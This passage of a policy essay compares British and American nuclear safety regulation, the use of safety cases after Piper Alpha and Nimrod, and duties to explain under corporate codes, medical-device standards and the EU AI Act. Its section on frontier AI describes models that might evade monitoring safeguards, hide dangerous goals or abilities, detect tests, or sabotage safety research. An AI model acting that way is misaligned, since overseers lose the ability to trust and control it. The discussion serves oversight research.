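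| Britain, factor of 10 | £450,000 | No |
| Britain, factor of 10, cancer deaths | £900,000 | No, but only just |
| United States | About £160,000 | No |

On these figures, neither country requires the modification. The British rule is stricter than the American one only when the disproportion factor exceeds about 3.6, because the American value of a prevented death is much higher. Discounting future benefits, as economists usually do, would lower all four amounts.

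But deaths are only part of the harm. If the accident would also cause £1 billion of evacuation and clean-up costs, the modification would save an expected £1.8 million of that, which is more than it costs. Analysts in both countries can count such costs, and for a serious nuclear accident they may be much larger than the value of the lives lost. A dispute about whether to fit a filter or a second pump may therefore depend more on estimates of contaminated land than on the official value of a life.

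The two rules clearly give different results when nobody knows the probability. Suppose a second credible study puts the probability of an accident at 1 in 1,000 a year, which the modification would cut to 1 in 10,000, and the deaths would fall at random among the 1,000 residents. The modification would then avert an expected 0.18 deaths. Even a modest British factor of three would justify spending £1.35 million, and the American figure would be about £1.6 million, so on this estimate both rules require the modification. If no one can say which study is right, the NRC's staff have not made their case and the plant stays as it is. The British operator would have to fit the modification, because it has not shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

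Two facts could make the calculation irrelevant. If similar British plants already had the modification, ONR would probably treat it as relevant good practice and expect the operator to adopt it. If an American plant needed the modification to comply with its licence, the NRC could require it without weighing the cost.

Operators have a reasonable argument for the American rule. They finance a plant on the basis of an approved design, and a regulator who can add requirements without justifying them may add many with tiny benefits. The British rule addresses a different problem. The regulator often cannot know what further precautions are possible or what they would really cost. An operator that must justify inaction has a reason to find out, whereas one protected from backfits may prefer not to study improvements that the regulator could then require.

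### Executive Order 14300 and the NRC's new rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that the order required the agency to rewrite its regulations wholesale, consider nuclear power's economic and security benefits as well as safety, and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. An executive order cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, so adequate protection is still the legal minimum, and the court's ban on considering cost when setting that minimum still applies.

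The NRC completed its new hearing rule in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most hearings should now take about a year, instead of the several years they often took before. A hearing will start soon after the presiding officer admits an objection, without waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review. The standards for a licence have not changed. This benefits applicants with sound designs, who no longer have to wait years for an answer. The NRC estimated in its March proposal that faster hearings would save all sides about $52 million over five years.

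The proposal also asked objectors to provide more of their evidence at the start. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, favoured quicker hearings but criticised this change in *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden*. It wanted objectors to argue the full merits only after the NRC had admitted their objection. The applicant would bear the burden of persuasion either way, but a heavier burden of production on objectors can end a case before the burden of persuasion matters, particularly if local residents must find an expert before they can read the NRC staff's assessment.

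Another October rule lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War authorised. The NRC describes this as an additional means of demonstrating a design's safety functions. It makes little sense to repeat a good test only because a different agency supervised it, but reviewers may rely too heavily on data from a small reactor at a remote site when judging a commercial one near a town. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify differences in design, site and hazards that could affect safety, and must still prove that they comply with every requirement.

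In November 2026 the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. The committee would focus on new kinds of design and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change, and experts' time is probably better spent on a new type of reactor than on the tenth copy of an old one. But the 737 MAX was a modified version of a familiar design, and its reviewers needed someone to notice the small part that was new.

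The largest proposals are still pending. In July 2026 the NRC published a 553-page package, which Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes in detail. One part would make it harder for the NRC to order changes to a certified design during construction, because greater standardisation would no longer count as a reason. The agency cites the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where some of the design changes that needed its approval may not have mattered for safety. Changing a half-built reactor is very expensive, so it seems sensible to require a stronger reason than standardisation. But plants of the same type may then differ more, which would make it harder to apply lessons from one to the others.

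Other parts of the package would leave more decisions to the operator. An operator could change its plant without asking the NRC first if it used its own probabilistic risk model to show that the change would cause no "more than minimal increase" in risk. Power Magazine reports that the NRC expects this to better separate changes that need review from those that don't. That depends on the quality of the model, which the operator also maintains. The package would also focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". This could save a lot of work on far-fetched accidents, but somebody has to judge which accidents are far-fetched, and that judgment can be wrong. The tsunami at Fukushima was much higher than the plant was designed to withstand.

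A separate NRC proposal would abolish the closest American equivalent of the British duty. Since the 1970s, users of radioactive material have had to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are below the legal limits. The principle covers exposure to radiation, including in hospitals and universities, but does not require operators to keep reducing the risk of reactor accidents. The NRC would replace ALARA with specific measures that become more demanding as workers' doses approach the limits.

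ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports arguments for and against the proposal. The dose limits would stay, including 100 millirem a year for members of the public, about the dose from ten chest X-rays. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calls ALARA a "moving target". The industry's trade association says companies will keep reducing doses anyway, and they have a reason to, since work in areas of higher radiation is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still below the limits.

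The proposal would make compliance easier to check. A company could no longer be in breach for failing to take a cheap precaution that nobody had written down, which would help the company but disadvantage the people whose doses the precaution would have reduced. Operators also have a stronger incentive to reduce doses for workers inside a plant than for people outside it, because slow work costs them money and a neighbour's small extra risk of cancer does not.

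In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 2027 as the expected date for final versions of both July proposals. The ALARA requirement remains in force until then.

### The British reforms

In Britain, the complaint was the opposite, that operators were doing too much to justify risks that were already small. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reported in November 2025 that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. The Taskforce found that safety cases had grown longer and more complicated and that regulators sometimes duplicated each other's work, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), in which ONR explains its response. The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. They include a single commission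 for nuclear regulation, which needs legislation. ONR is acting as lead regulator in the meantime.

The burden of proof helps to explain how this could happen. An operator that must prove gross disproportion to an inspector who has no fixed number for it may find it cheaper to write another report or install another pump than to argue. The inspector, like a drug reviewer, has more to fear from an accident than from a delay. In November 2026, industry leaders replied jointly to a letter from the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who had asked them and their regulators to deal with "excessive risk aversion". They warned that Britain risked an energy security gap without urgent reform, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). They may be right about the paperwork, but their companies would save money from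 lighter regulation, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex doubt that such evidence exists. Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) sets out their argument that the government, in making its case, relies on assumption, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect that part of the motive is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. Their point about the missing comparison is a fair criticism of the claim that the country needs more reactors quickly. It is weaker against the narrower claim that some safety cases are too long, which could be true even if Britain never built another reactor.

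ONR has already clarified one part of the ALARP test, relevant good practice. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes the new policy, in which ONR emphasises that good practice is a concept regulators use and that no law prescribes it. Inspectors may draw on official codes, published guidance and international sources. The policy should help operators with unusual designs argue that another precaution works as well as the customary one. It could also weaken the most practical protection against self-serving cost calculations, if inspectors become reluctant to insist on what similar plants already do. ONR says that the policy does not lower the standard required.

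The Office for Nuclear Regulation is revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases and which contain numerical targets for risk. The final version is expected in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The government wants to finish its wider overhaul of nuclear rules by the end of 2027 and to cut the assessment of a new reactor design to two years (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

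Progress has been slow on how far below the tolerability limits an operator must still reduce risk, the question that matters most for residual risk. Wangmo reports that at the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress and that some promised clarifications, including of risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. Clearer definitions could spare operators a lot of analysis of risks near 1 in a million a year. They could also reduce protection without changing the statute, if they required inspectors to accept a smaller disproportion factor. For now, a British operator that leaves a risk unreduced must still meet the test from *Edwards* and, if prosecuted, must prove under section 40 that it did.

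## Safety cases and how regulators judge them

When a British nuclear operator leaves a risk unreduced, it has to justify the decision in its safety case. The safety case has to cover each stage of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning, according to *Safety cases*, a guide the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026. A reactor's safety case usually fills many documents, with an overall report supported by calculations, test results and maintenance records.

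### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement the operator must show to be true, for example that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal use and foreseeable faults. Evidence is information that supports the claim, such as experiments or operating records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The operator must also state its assumptions and the operating context, meaning the conditions in which the claim holds.

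Suppose that the installer of the ropeless, magnet-driven lift has to write a full safety case for it. A very small one, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operating context | An office block with ten floors, at most eight passengers, a dry indoor shaft, monthly maintenance |
| Main claim | The chance that the car falls is below 1 in a million a year |
| Supporting claims | The magnets lose power at most twice a year. Each of two emergency brakes fails to grip in fewer than 1 in 2,000 power failures |
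| Evidence | Ten years of electricity records for the building. 6,000 test stops with each brake, without a failure |
| Argument | The car falls only if the power and both brakes fail: 2 × 1/2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1 in 2 million a year |
| Assumptions | The two brakes fail independently of each other. They work as well in the building as they did in the tests |

The test results are good evidence about each brake, because a brake that failed on average once in 2,000 stops would have only about a 5% chance of completing 6,000 without a failure. The weak point is the assumption that the brakes fail independently. Both grip the same rail, and grease on it could make them fail together. If that happened in 1 in 10,000 power failures, the car would fall with a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, 200 times the limit. The tests could not have revealed this if the manufacturer tested one brake at a time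 on a clean rail.

A compliance checklist for the same lift would list two brakes, 6,000 passed test stops for each brake and a monthly visit from a mechanic. An installer who meets every item has followed the rules, and whoever wrote the rules is responsible for whether they are sufficient. A risk assessment, which identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how serious it is, would provide the figure of 1 in 2 million. In a safety case, the installer must also justify that figure and explain why a risk of that size is acceptable. Under the British duty to keep reducing risk, that would include explaining why a second rail would cost grossly more than it is worth.

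### How ONR examines one

ONR's inspectors can seldom read a whole safety case. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, advises them to work out what a good submission should contain before reading much of it. An inspector who begins with the operator's reasoning may follow it without noticing what is missing, and omissions are often the most serious faults. An inspector who knew about brakes would expect the lift's safety case to discuss dirty rails, and would ask why it didn't.

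The inspector then reviews the main claims and samples the rest, mostly where the consequences are serious or the design is new. One technique is the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows one narrow topic through several layers of references to the original data. If an operator claims that a pump starts within ten seconds, the inspector might trace the figure to a report and then to a test, and find that the test used a different model of pump. A careless step in one place suggests there are others. Sampling can still miss an isolated mistake, and the method relies heavily on inspectors knowing the subject well enough to have their own expectations.

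Inspectors have to be careful with spoken assurances. If a point is central to the safety case, the operator must supply evidence for it, even if this means repeating the original work. On a minor point, an inspector may take a competent person's word but should record that person's name. ONR sometimes commissions its own tests to check an operator's arguments, according to its *Nuclear site licensing*.

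Dallas says that the operator must demonstrate safety and that inspectors should not be too reluctant to reject a submission that fails to do so. This puts the burden of persuasion on the operator, since an inspector can reject the safety case without showing that the plant is dangerous. The operator does not, however, have to reach a fixed probability.

ONR can stop the work if it rejects a safety case. Its *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes "hold points", stages that an operator may not pass without ONR's permission. Some are based on powers in the site licence, and ignoring these is an offence. Others are based on the operator's own procedures and have no statutory force, but ONR can use its licence powers if the operator disregards them.

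ONR may set hold points during construction, before there is any radioactive material on the site. This prevents a company from building first and then arguing that changing the design would now be grossly disproportionate. After accepting a safety case, ONR normally expects a full review at least every ten years. The 2026 guide adds that operators should disclose where they have used AI to draft or analyse a safety case.

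### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, started a series of fires that destroyed it and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to the energy secretary's account in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, Cullen blamed communication failures and weak management, and thought Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

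Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found individual faults, but Cullen thought they paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. The company had paid a fine after an earlier fatal accident in which its system for authorising maintenance work broke down. The same system appears to have contributed to the disaster. There were also few inspectors. An opposition spokesman told Parliament that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. The minister replied that the total number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60.

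Cullen recommended that the operator of every installation prepare a safety case covering its management system, its major hazards, a temporary refuge and the means of escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Some detailed rules would remain, but most regulations would set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. The earlier regime had applied the same rigid rules to every installation and enforced them by inspection, as Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991) explained.

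The government accepted Cullen's recommendations and moved offshore safety to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, nobody could lawfully operate an installation after November 1995 unless HSE had accepted its safety case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that an operator had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might prevent it. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and was unwilling to commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

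### Nimrod and the tendency to look for support

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), BAE Systems had drawn it up with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

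Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct in Nimrod XV230. BAE Systems had listed this hazard but had not assessed it properly. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that the company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that the fire hazard was both. Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Air force staff at the aircraft's base did not know the original safety case existed, and ONR notes in its summary of the review that only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems, gave full access to it.

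Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, regards this kind of failure as a weakness of the method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016; first circulated in 2011) criticises safety cases largely because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is safe when they should be looking for ways it could fail. The installer has good reason to count successful stops, but nobody on the project benefits from testing the ropeless lift on a greased rail.

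Leveson also suggests that regulators can pick up the bias by reading the author's argument and beginning to think in the same way. ONR's advice to form expectations first is a sensible precaution against this. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, but they reject others that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who make findings for civil aviation authorities don't suffer badly from the same bias. The 737 MAX suggests they sometimes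 do, since Boeing's staff relied on a convenient assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Any regime that asks a company to prove its own product safe risks this bias, and the risk is probably greater with a safety case because the company chooses the argument as well as the evidence.

The usual remedy is independent challenge. Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave endorsed, observed that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can criticise it. The Nimrod project had a reviewer, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised it too, so appointing one is not enough. The reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find a serious mistake, and someone must be able to halt the project if the reviewer finds one.

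ONR expects an operator to identify optimism, uncertainty and potential weaknesses in its safety case and to explain what it is doing about them. An inspector can start with these, although authors may disclose only doubts that they can easily answer. Some researchers also want to calculate a numerical level of confidence in the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offer a worked example with a plausible answer, without testing the technique in an experiment. It would be more useful to state a specific doubt, such as that nobody has tested the brakes on a greasy rail, than to give a calculated confidence of 97%.

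Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not assume safety. In his review, he also asked for risk cases to be short, easy to understand and written in-house (Risktec, *The folly of ‘paper safety’*). In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) again proposed the new name and listed excessive length, obscure language and routine outsourcing among the faults of the Nimrod safety case. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his (2009) statement on the *Nimrod Review*.

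A new name does not change who writes the document or what they hope to show. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "risk case" for something more demanding. It recommends that whoever reviews a safety case for an advanced AI system should also review an opposing case that the system is dangerous, which in effect puts the system on trial. This deals with confirmation bias more directly, because the people writing the opposing case succeed by finding flaws. A team whose job was to make the lift fall would probably try grease early on. But it would need access to the lift, and it could still miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

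### Evidence that safety cases work

Of the five studies in HSE's 1995 evaluation of the offshore regime, the most relevant to accidents compared risk estimates from before and after safety improvements in 13 safety cases, which covered about 8% of the offshore workforce. Based on operators' figures, expected deaths on these installations fell by 70%, from about 4 a year to about 1.2. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. On one of them, which began production in 1978, the estimated yearly risk of death for someone on board fell from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000.

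These death figures were predictions, and much of the safety work was still being planned. The operators and their contractors made the estimates, and an operator that wants its safety case accepted has an interest in showing a large improvement. HSE used only safety cases that contained suitable figures, and it did not test whether those cases were typical. It also acknowledged that some of the reduction came from other laws, commercial reorganisation or the industry's own response to Piper Alpha. The study had no comparison group of platforms without safety cases, so it could not separate the effect of safety cases from these other causes.

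The surveys of people offshore have similar limits. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Managers at nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others mainly credited the Cullen report. In a separate survey of 1,102 workers, conducted mostly at heliports on their way to work, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. That confidence may reflect real improvement, but the Nimrod safety case also gave people confidence. Nearly a quarter of the workers thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE.

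HSE estimated that companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on the regime by the end of 1995. Before the regulations came in, HSE's economists had forecast that better equipment would reduce the risk of a major disaster by 90% within three years.

Accident records can hardly test such a forecast, because major disasters are so rare. Suppose that without safety cases a disaster like Piper Alpha would happen once in 20 years on average. The chance of having none in 30 years would still be 22%. If safety cases cut the risk by 90%, that chance would rise to 86%. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore be about four times as likely if the forecast was right. That is some evidence for the forecast but not a lot, and any other improvement since 1988 could explain the record equally well.

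Smaller accidents and near misses happen more often, so they are more informative. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, The Press and Journal reported HSE's warning that some operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster" and needed to do more to reduce gas releases. Platforms with accepted safety cases can still be dangerous, though this does not show how safe they would have been under the old rules.

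Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that hardly anyone has established whether other safety activities work or are worth their cost either. That is a fair reply to critics who would replace safety cases with a method that has no better evidence behind it. The most persuasive evidence for safety cases is that offshore records show review led operators to find and correct specific faults. The records are much weaker evidence on whether strict rules and an equally well-staffed inspectorate would have found the same faults.

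### Adapting safety cases to AI

In 2024 several researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is a level of risk that the system must not exceed, and the scope corresponds to the operating context. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

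The example safety case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model cannot do serious harm because it lacks certain dangerous abilities. The evidence is test results, expert opinion about which abilities would be dangerous, and a report by outsiders who tried to make the model do harm. The safety case allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for some further training. Beyond these allowances, the developer must write a new safety case.

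Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this sketch would be good enough in practice. The hardest step is getting from test results to a figure like 1 in 10 million a year, since no test of a model's abilities yields one. The developer would have to argue that a model that fails the tests is almost certainly harmless, which the tests themselves cannot show.

Buhl and colleagues also compare safety cases with specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Rules are clearer, cheaper to follow and easier for outsiders to check. But a regulator may not know which precautions work, and a poor rule can take years to change. Developers generally know more about their own models than a regulator does, and only a few companies would have to write safety cases, so a regulator could give each one proper attention. On balance, they consider safety cases useful for the systems with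 the highest risks.

When nobody knows what the rules should be, the argument for flexibility is strong, but safety cases are also harder to review. ONR's inspectors can form expectations before they read a safety case because the nuclear industry has decades of established good practice. An AI regulator would have much less to compare a submission with. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a related criticism by the legal scholar Rena Steinzor, that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them. A country that adopts safety cases therefore needs inspectors like ONR's more than it needs the documents themselves.

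According to Clymer and colleagues, a developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit, for example 0.1% over the period of use. They distinguish four kinds of argument a developer could make, and expect developers to move from one to the next as models become more powerful.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What makes it hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
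| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may overlook a method that a user or the model would find |
| Control | The model could not cause one given safeguards such as monitoring | The model or a user may find a way around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | It may behave differently outside the tests |
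| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The developer must first show that the adviser is trustworthy |

For an inability argument, a developer asks experts to think of ways to cause a catastrophe with the model. They then design test tasks that the model would need to be able to do to carry out those plans. If the model still fails after the developer trains it specifically on these tasks, that is good evidence that it can't carry out the plans. For a control argument, the experts assume that the model will do its worst and try to defeat the safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is harder to make because a model might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen examples of such arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models, and none scored full marks on all three.

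Developers now publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on managing severe risks, and long reports of test results when they release a model. Those who follow the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a Model Report. Some of these documents come close to being safety cases. For example, Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, argues for a conclusion about risk as well as presenting results. The company used "sabotage" to mean a model working inside an organisation and tampering with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as by distorting safety research.

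Anthropic's main claim was that this risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals of its own and was not good enough at deception to have hidden them from the tests. It also relied on monitoring and other safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is mainly an argument from trustworthiness, with elements of inability and control. Anthropic put no number on the claim, so a reader could not tell how much higher the risk would have to be before Anthropic considered it unacceptable.

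The weakest step is the inference from good behaviour in tests to the absence of dangerous goals, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The claim about deception is meant to fill this gap, but Anthropic also relied largely on tests to measure the ability to deceive, and a model that could hide its abilities might pass both sets. The argument's two main supports are therefore less independent than they look. The argument still has some force, because fooling many different tests is harder than fooling one, and the company also examined the model's internal workings.

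METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. It agreed with the overall conclusion but thought some of the supporting claims needed more evidence, partly because the model could sometimes detect that it was being tested. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting this outside criticism. But the model went on sale in early February, some days before the report came out, and METR did not publish its review until March. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model in response, but METR had no power to reject the safety argument and keep the model off the market.

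## Duties to explain, from company codes to the EU's AI rules

A law can require a company to give its reasons, as Anthropic did in its sabotage risk report, and still leave the decision to the company. Lawmakers in several fields have passed such laws, some long before AI was a concern.

### Four duties of rising strength

People often use "transparency" for several different obligations. For the installer of the ropeless lift, they would look like this:

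| Duty | What the installer must do | How the installer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose facts | Publish the brake tests and report any accidents | By leaving something out or getting it wrong |
| Give reasons | Say why the remaining risk seems acceptable | By giving no reasons, or reasons that would fit any lift |
| Justify against its own criteria | Publish a limit, such as a 1 in a million chance of a fall each year, and show that the lift is within it | By setting no limit, or by exceeding it and opening the lift anyway |
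| Convince someone who can refuse | Persuade a regulator that the lift is safe enough | By leaving the regulator unconvinced |

A duty to give reasons and a duty to justify a decision against one's own criteria are both explanation duties. A duty to disclose facts is not, because a lift installer can publish 6,000 successful test stops without saying whether it considers the lift safe enough. A duty to convince a regulator requires much explaining, but it is not an explanation duty, because the lift stays out of service if the regulator is not convinced.

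Stated criteria make an explanation much easier to check. Two engineers who disagree about whether a limit of 1 in a million is strict enough can still agree that a particular lift's risk exceeds it. A company that commits to a limit before seeing the test results also has less room to decide afterwards that they are good enough. But the company chooses the limit, so it can choose a lax one or loosen it when a product fails.

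### Comply or explain

The best-studied duty to explain concerns company boards. In 1992 a British committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote a code of good practice for boards. The committee had been set up after several companies collapsed soon after publishing healthy accounts. It recommended that companies listed on the stock exchange either follow the code or give reasons for departing from it, an approach that became known as "comply or explain".

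The current version, the UK Corporate Governance Code, provides that a chair should not stay for more than nine years after joining the board. A company may keep its chair for twelve, but the listing rules then require it to say so and explain why. Shareholders judge the explanation, and if they dislike it they can vote against the directors or sell their shares. The arrangement is flexible because a rule that suits a large bank may be wrong for a company still run by its founder.

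*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined how 245 large non-financial companies used this freedom between 1998 and 2004. Full compliance became much more common. But when companies departed from the code, they gave no explanation in about 17% of cases, although the listing rules required one. Many of the explanations they did give used standard wording that could have come from any company. A 2009 RiskMetrics study for the European Commission covered 270 companies in 18 countries and found the explanation inadequate in more than 60% of departures.

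Good explanations did seem to be informative. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno (2007) found that British companies with a genuine reason for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that followed it mechanically. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may write better reports. But it suggests that the weakness was that companies lost little by explaining badly. Regulators mostly left shareholders to judge the quality of explanations, and someone who owns a few hundred shares has little reason to study a paragraph about the chair's term of office.

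The record is discouraging for AI in one respect, because boards had an easier task than AI developers do. Readers can compare a company's conduct with a published code, so a missing explanation is easy to notice. Without an agreed rule, they have to work out what the company should have explained. Shareholders can also vote, but people who might be harmed by a company's product usually can't.

### Residual risk in medical devices

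Medical device makers have to explain a judgment about physical harm. The international standard ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, describes how. The manufacturer's senior managers set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and engineers turn it into criteria for a particular device. They identify the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them in the same order as under Guide 51, then compare the remaining risks with the criteria.

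A manufacturer that cannot practicably reduce a residual risk enough to meet the criteria may still try to show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. If it can't, it has to change the device, change the intended use, or abandon the device.

After judging each risk separately, the manufacturer must judge the overall residual risk. Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, could seriously injure a patient in 40 separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per treatment. Each risk might look acceptable alone, but together they would cause a serious injury in about 1 in 2,500 treatments.

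If the manufacturer accepts the overall risk, ISO 14971 requires it to tell users about the significant residual risks. This tells the doctor what can still go wrong when everyone does their job properly, so the doctor can decide whether the pump is worth using for a particular patient. It differs from a warning, which tells a nurse how to avoid an injury, for example by checking the tube for air.

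ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so it leaves manufacturers to decide what level is acceptable. But a notified body reviews most devices with more than minimal risk before they go on sale in the EU, and the FDA reviews many in the United States. Because these reviewers can often reject a manufacturer's explanation, the standard's success in medicine is weak evidence that requiring explanations works without outside review.

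### Who judges high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act's rule on residual risk comes almost word for word from medical device law. Article 9(5) covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a bank decide whom to lend to. The residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable".

The sentence does not specify who judges, but the rest of Article 9 makes it fairly clear that the provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market, judges first. The article requires the provider to run a risk-management system. A recital, one of the introductory passages that explain the law, adds that the provider should document and explain the measures it chose.

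The type of product determines whether anyone besides the provider assesses the system before it goes on sale. Providers of hiring and credit software assess their own conformity with the Act. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body also checks the device's AI against the Act's requirements. Providers of biometric systems can avoid outside assessment only by fully applying recognised standards. The same sentence therefore gives the maker of recruitment software a duty to explain, but gives the maker of an AI-controlled pump something much closer to a burden of persuasion.

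This result is odd in one way, because the case for an outside judge seems at least as strong for recruitment software as for the pump. A patient bears the pump's risk but also receives its benefit, so one judgment can weigh both. Recruitment software mainly benefits the employer, while a wrongly rejected applicant bears the harm and may never learn why they were rejected. Defenders of self-assessment can reply that a faulty pump may kill someone, and that there are too few qualified assessors to examine every piece of office software.

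National authorities can investigate a high-risk system after it goes on sale and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Many countries were slow to prepare for this. Only eight member states had reported a single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, providers have no duty under Article 9(5) to judge whether residual risk is acceptable.

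### The Code of Practice

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes a model is powerful enough to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 does not specify how low the risk must be, and it does not use the word "acceptable".

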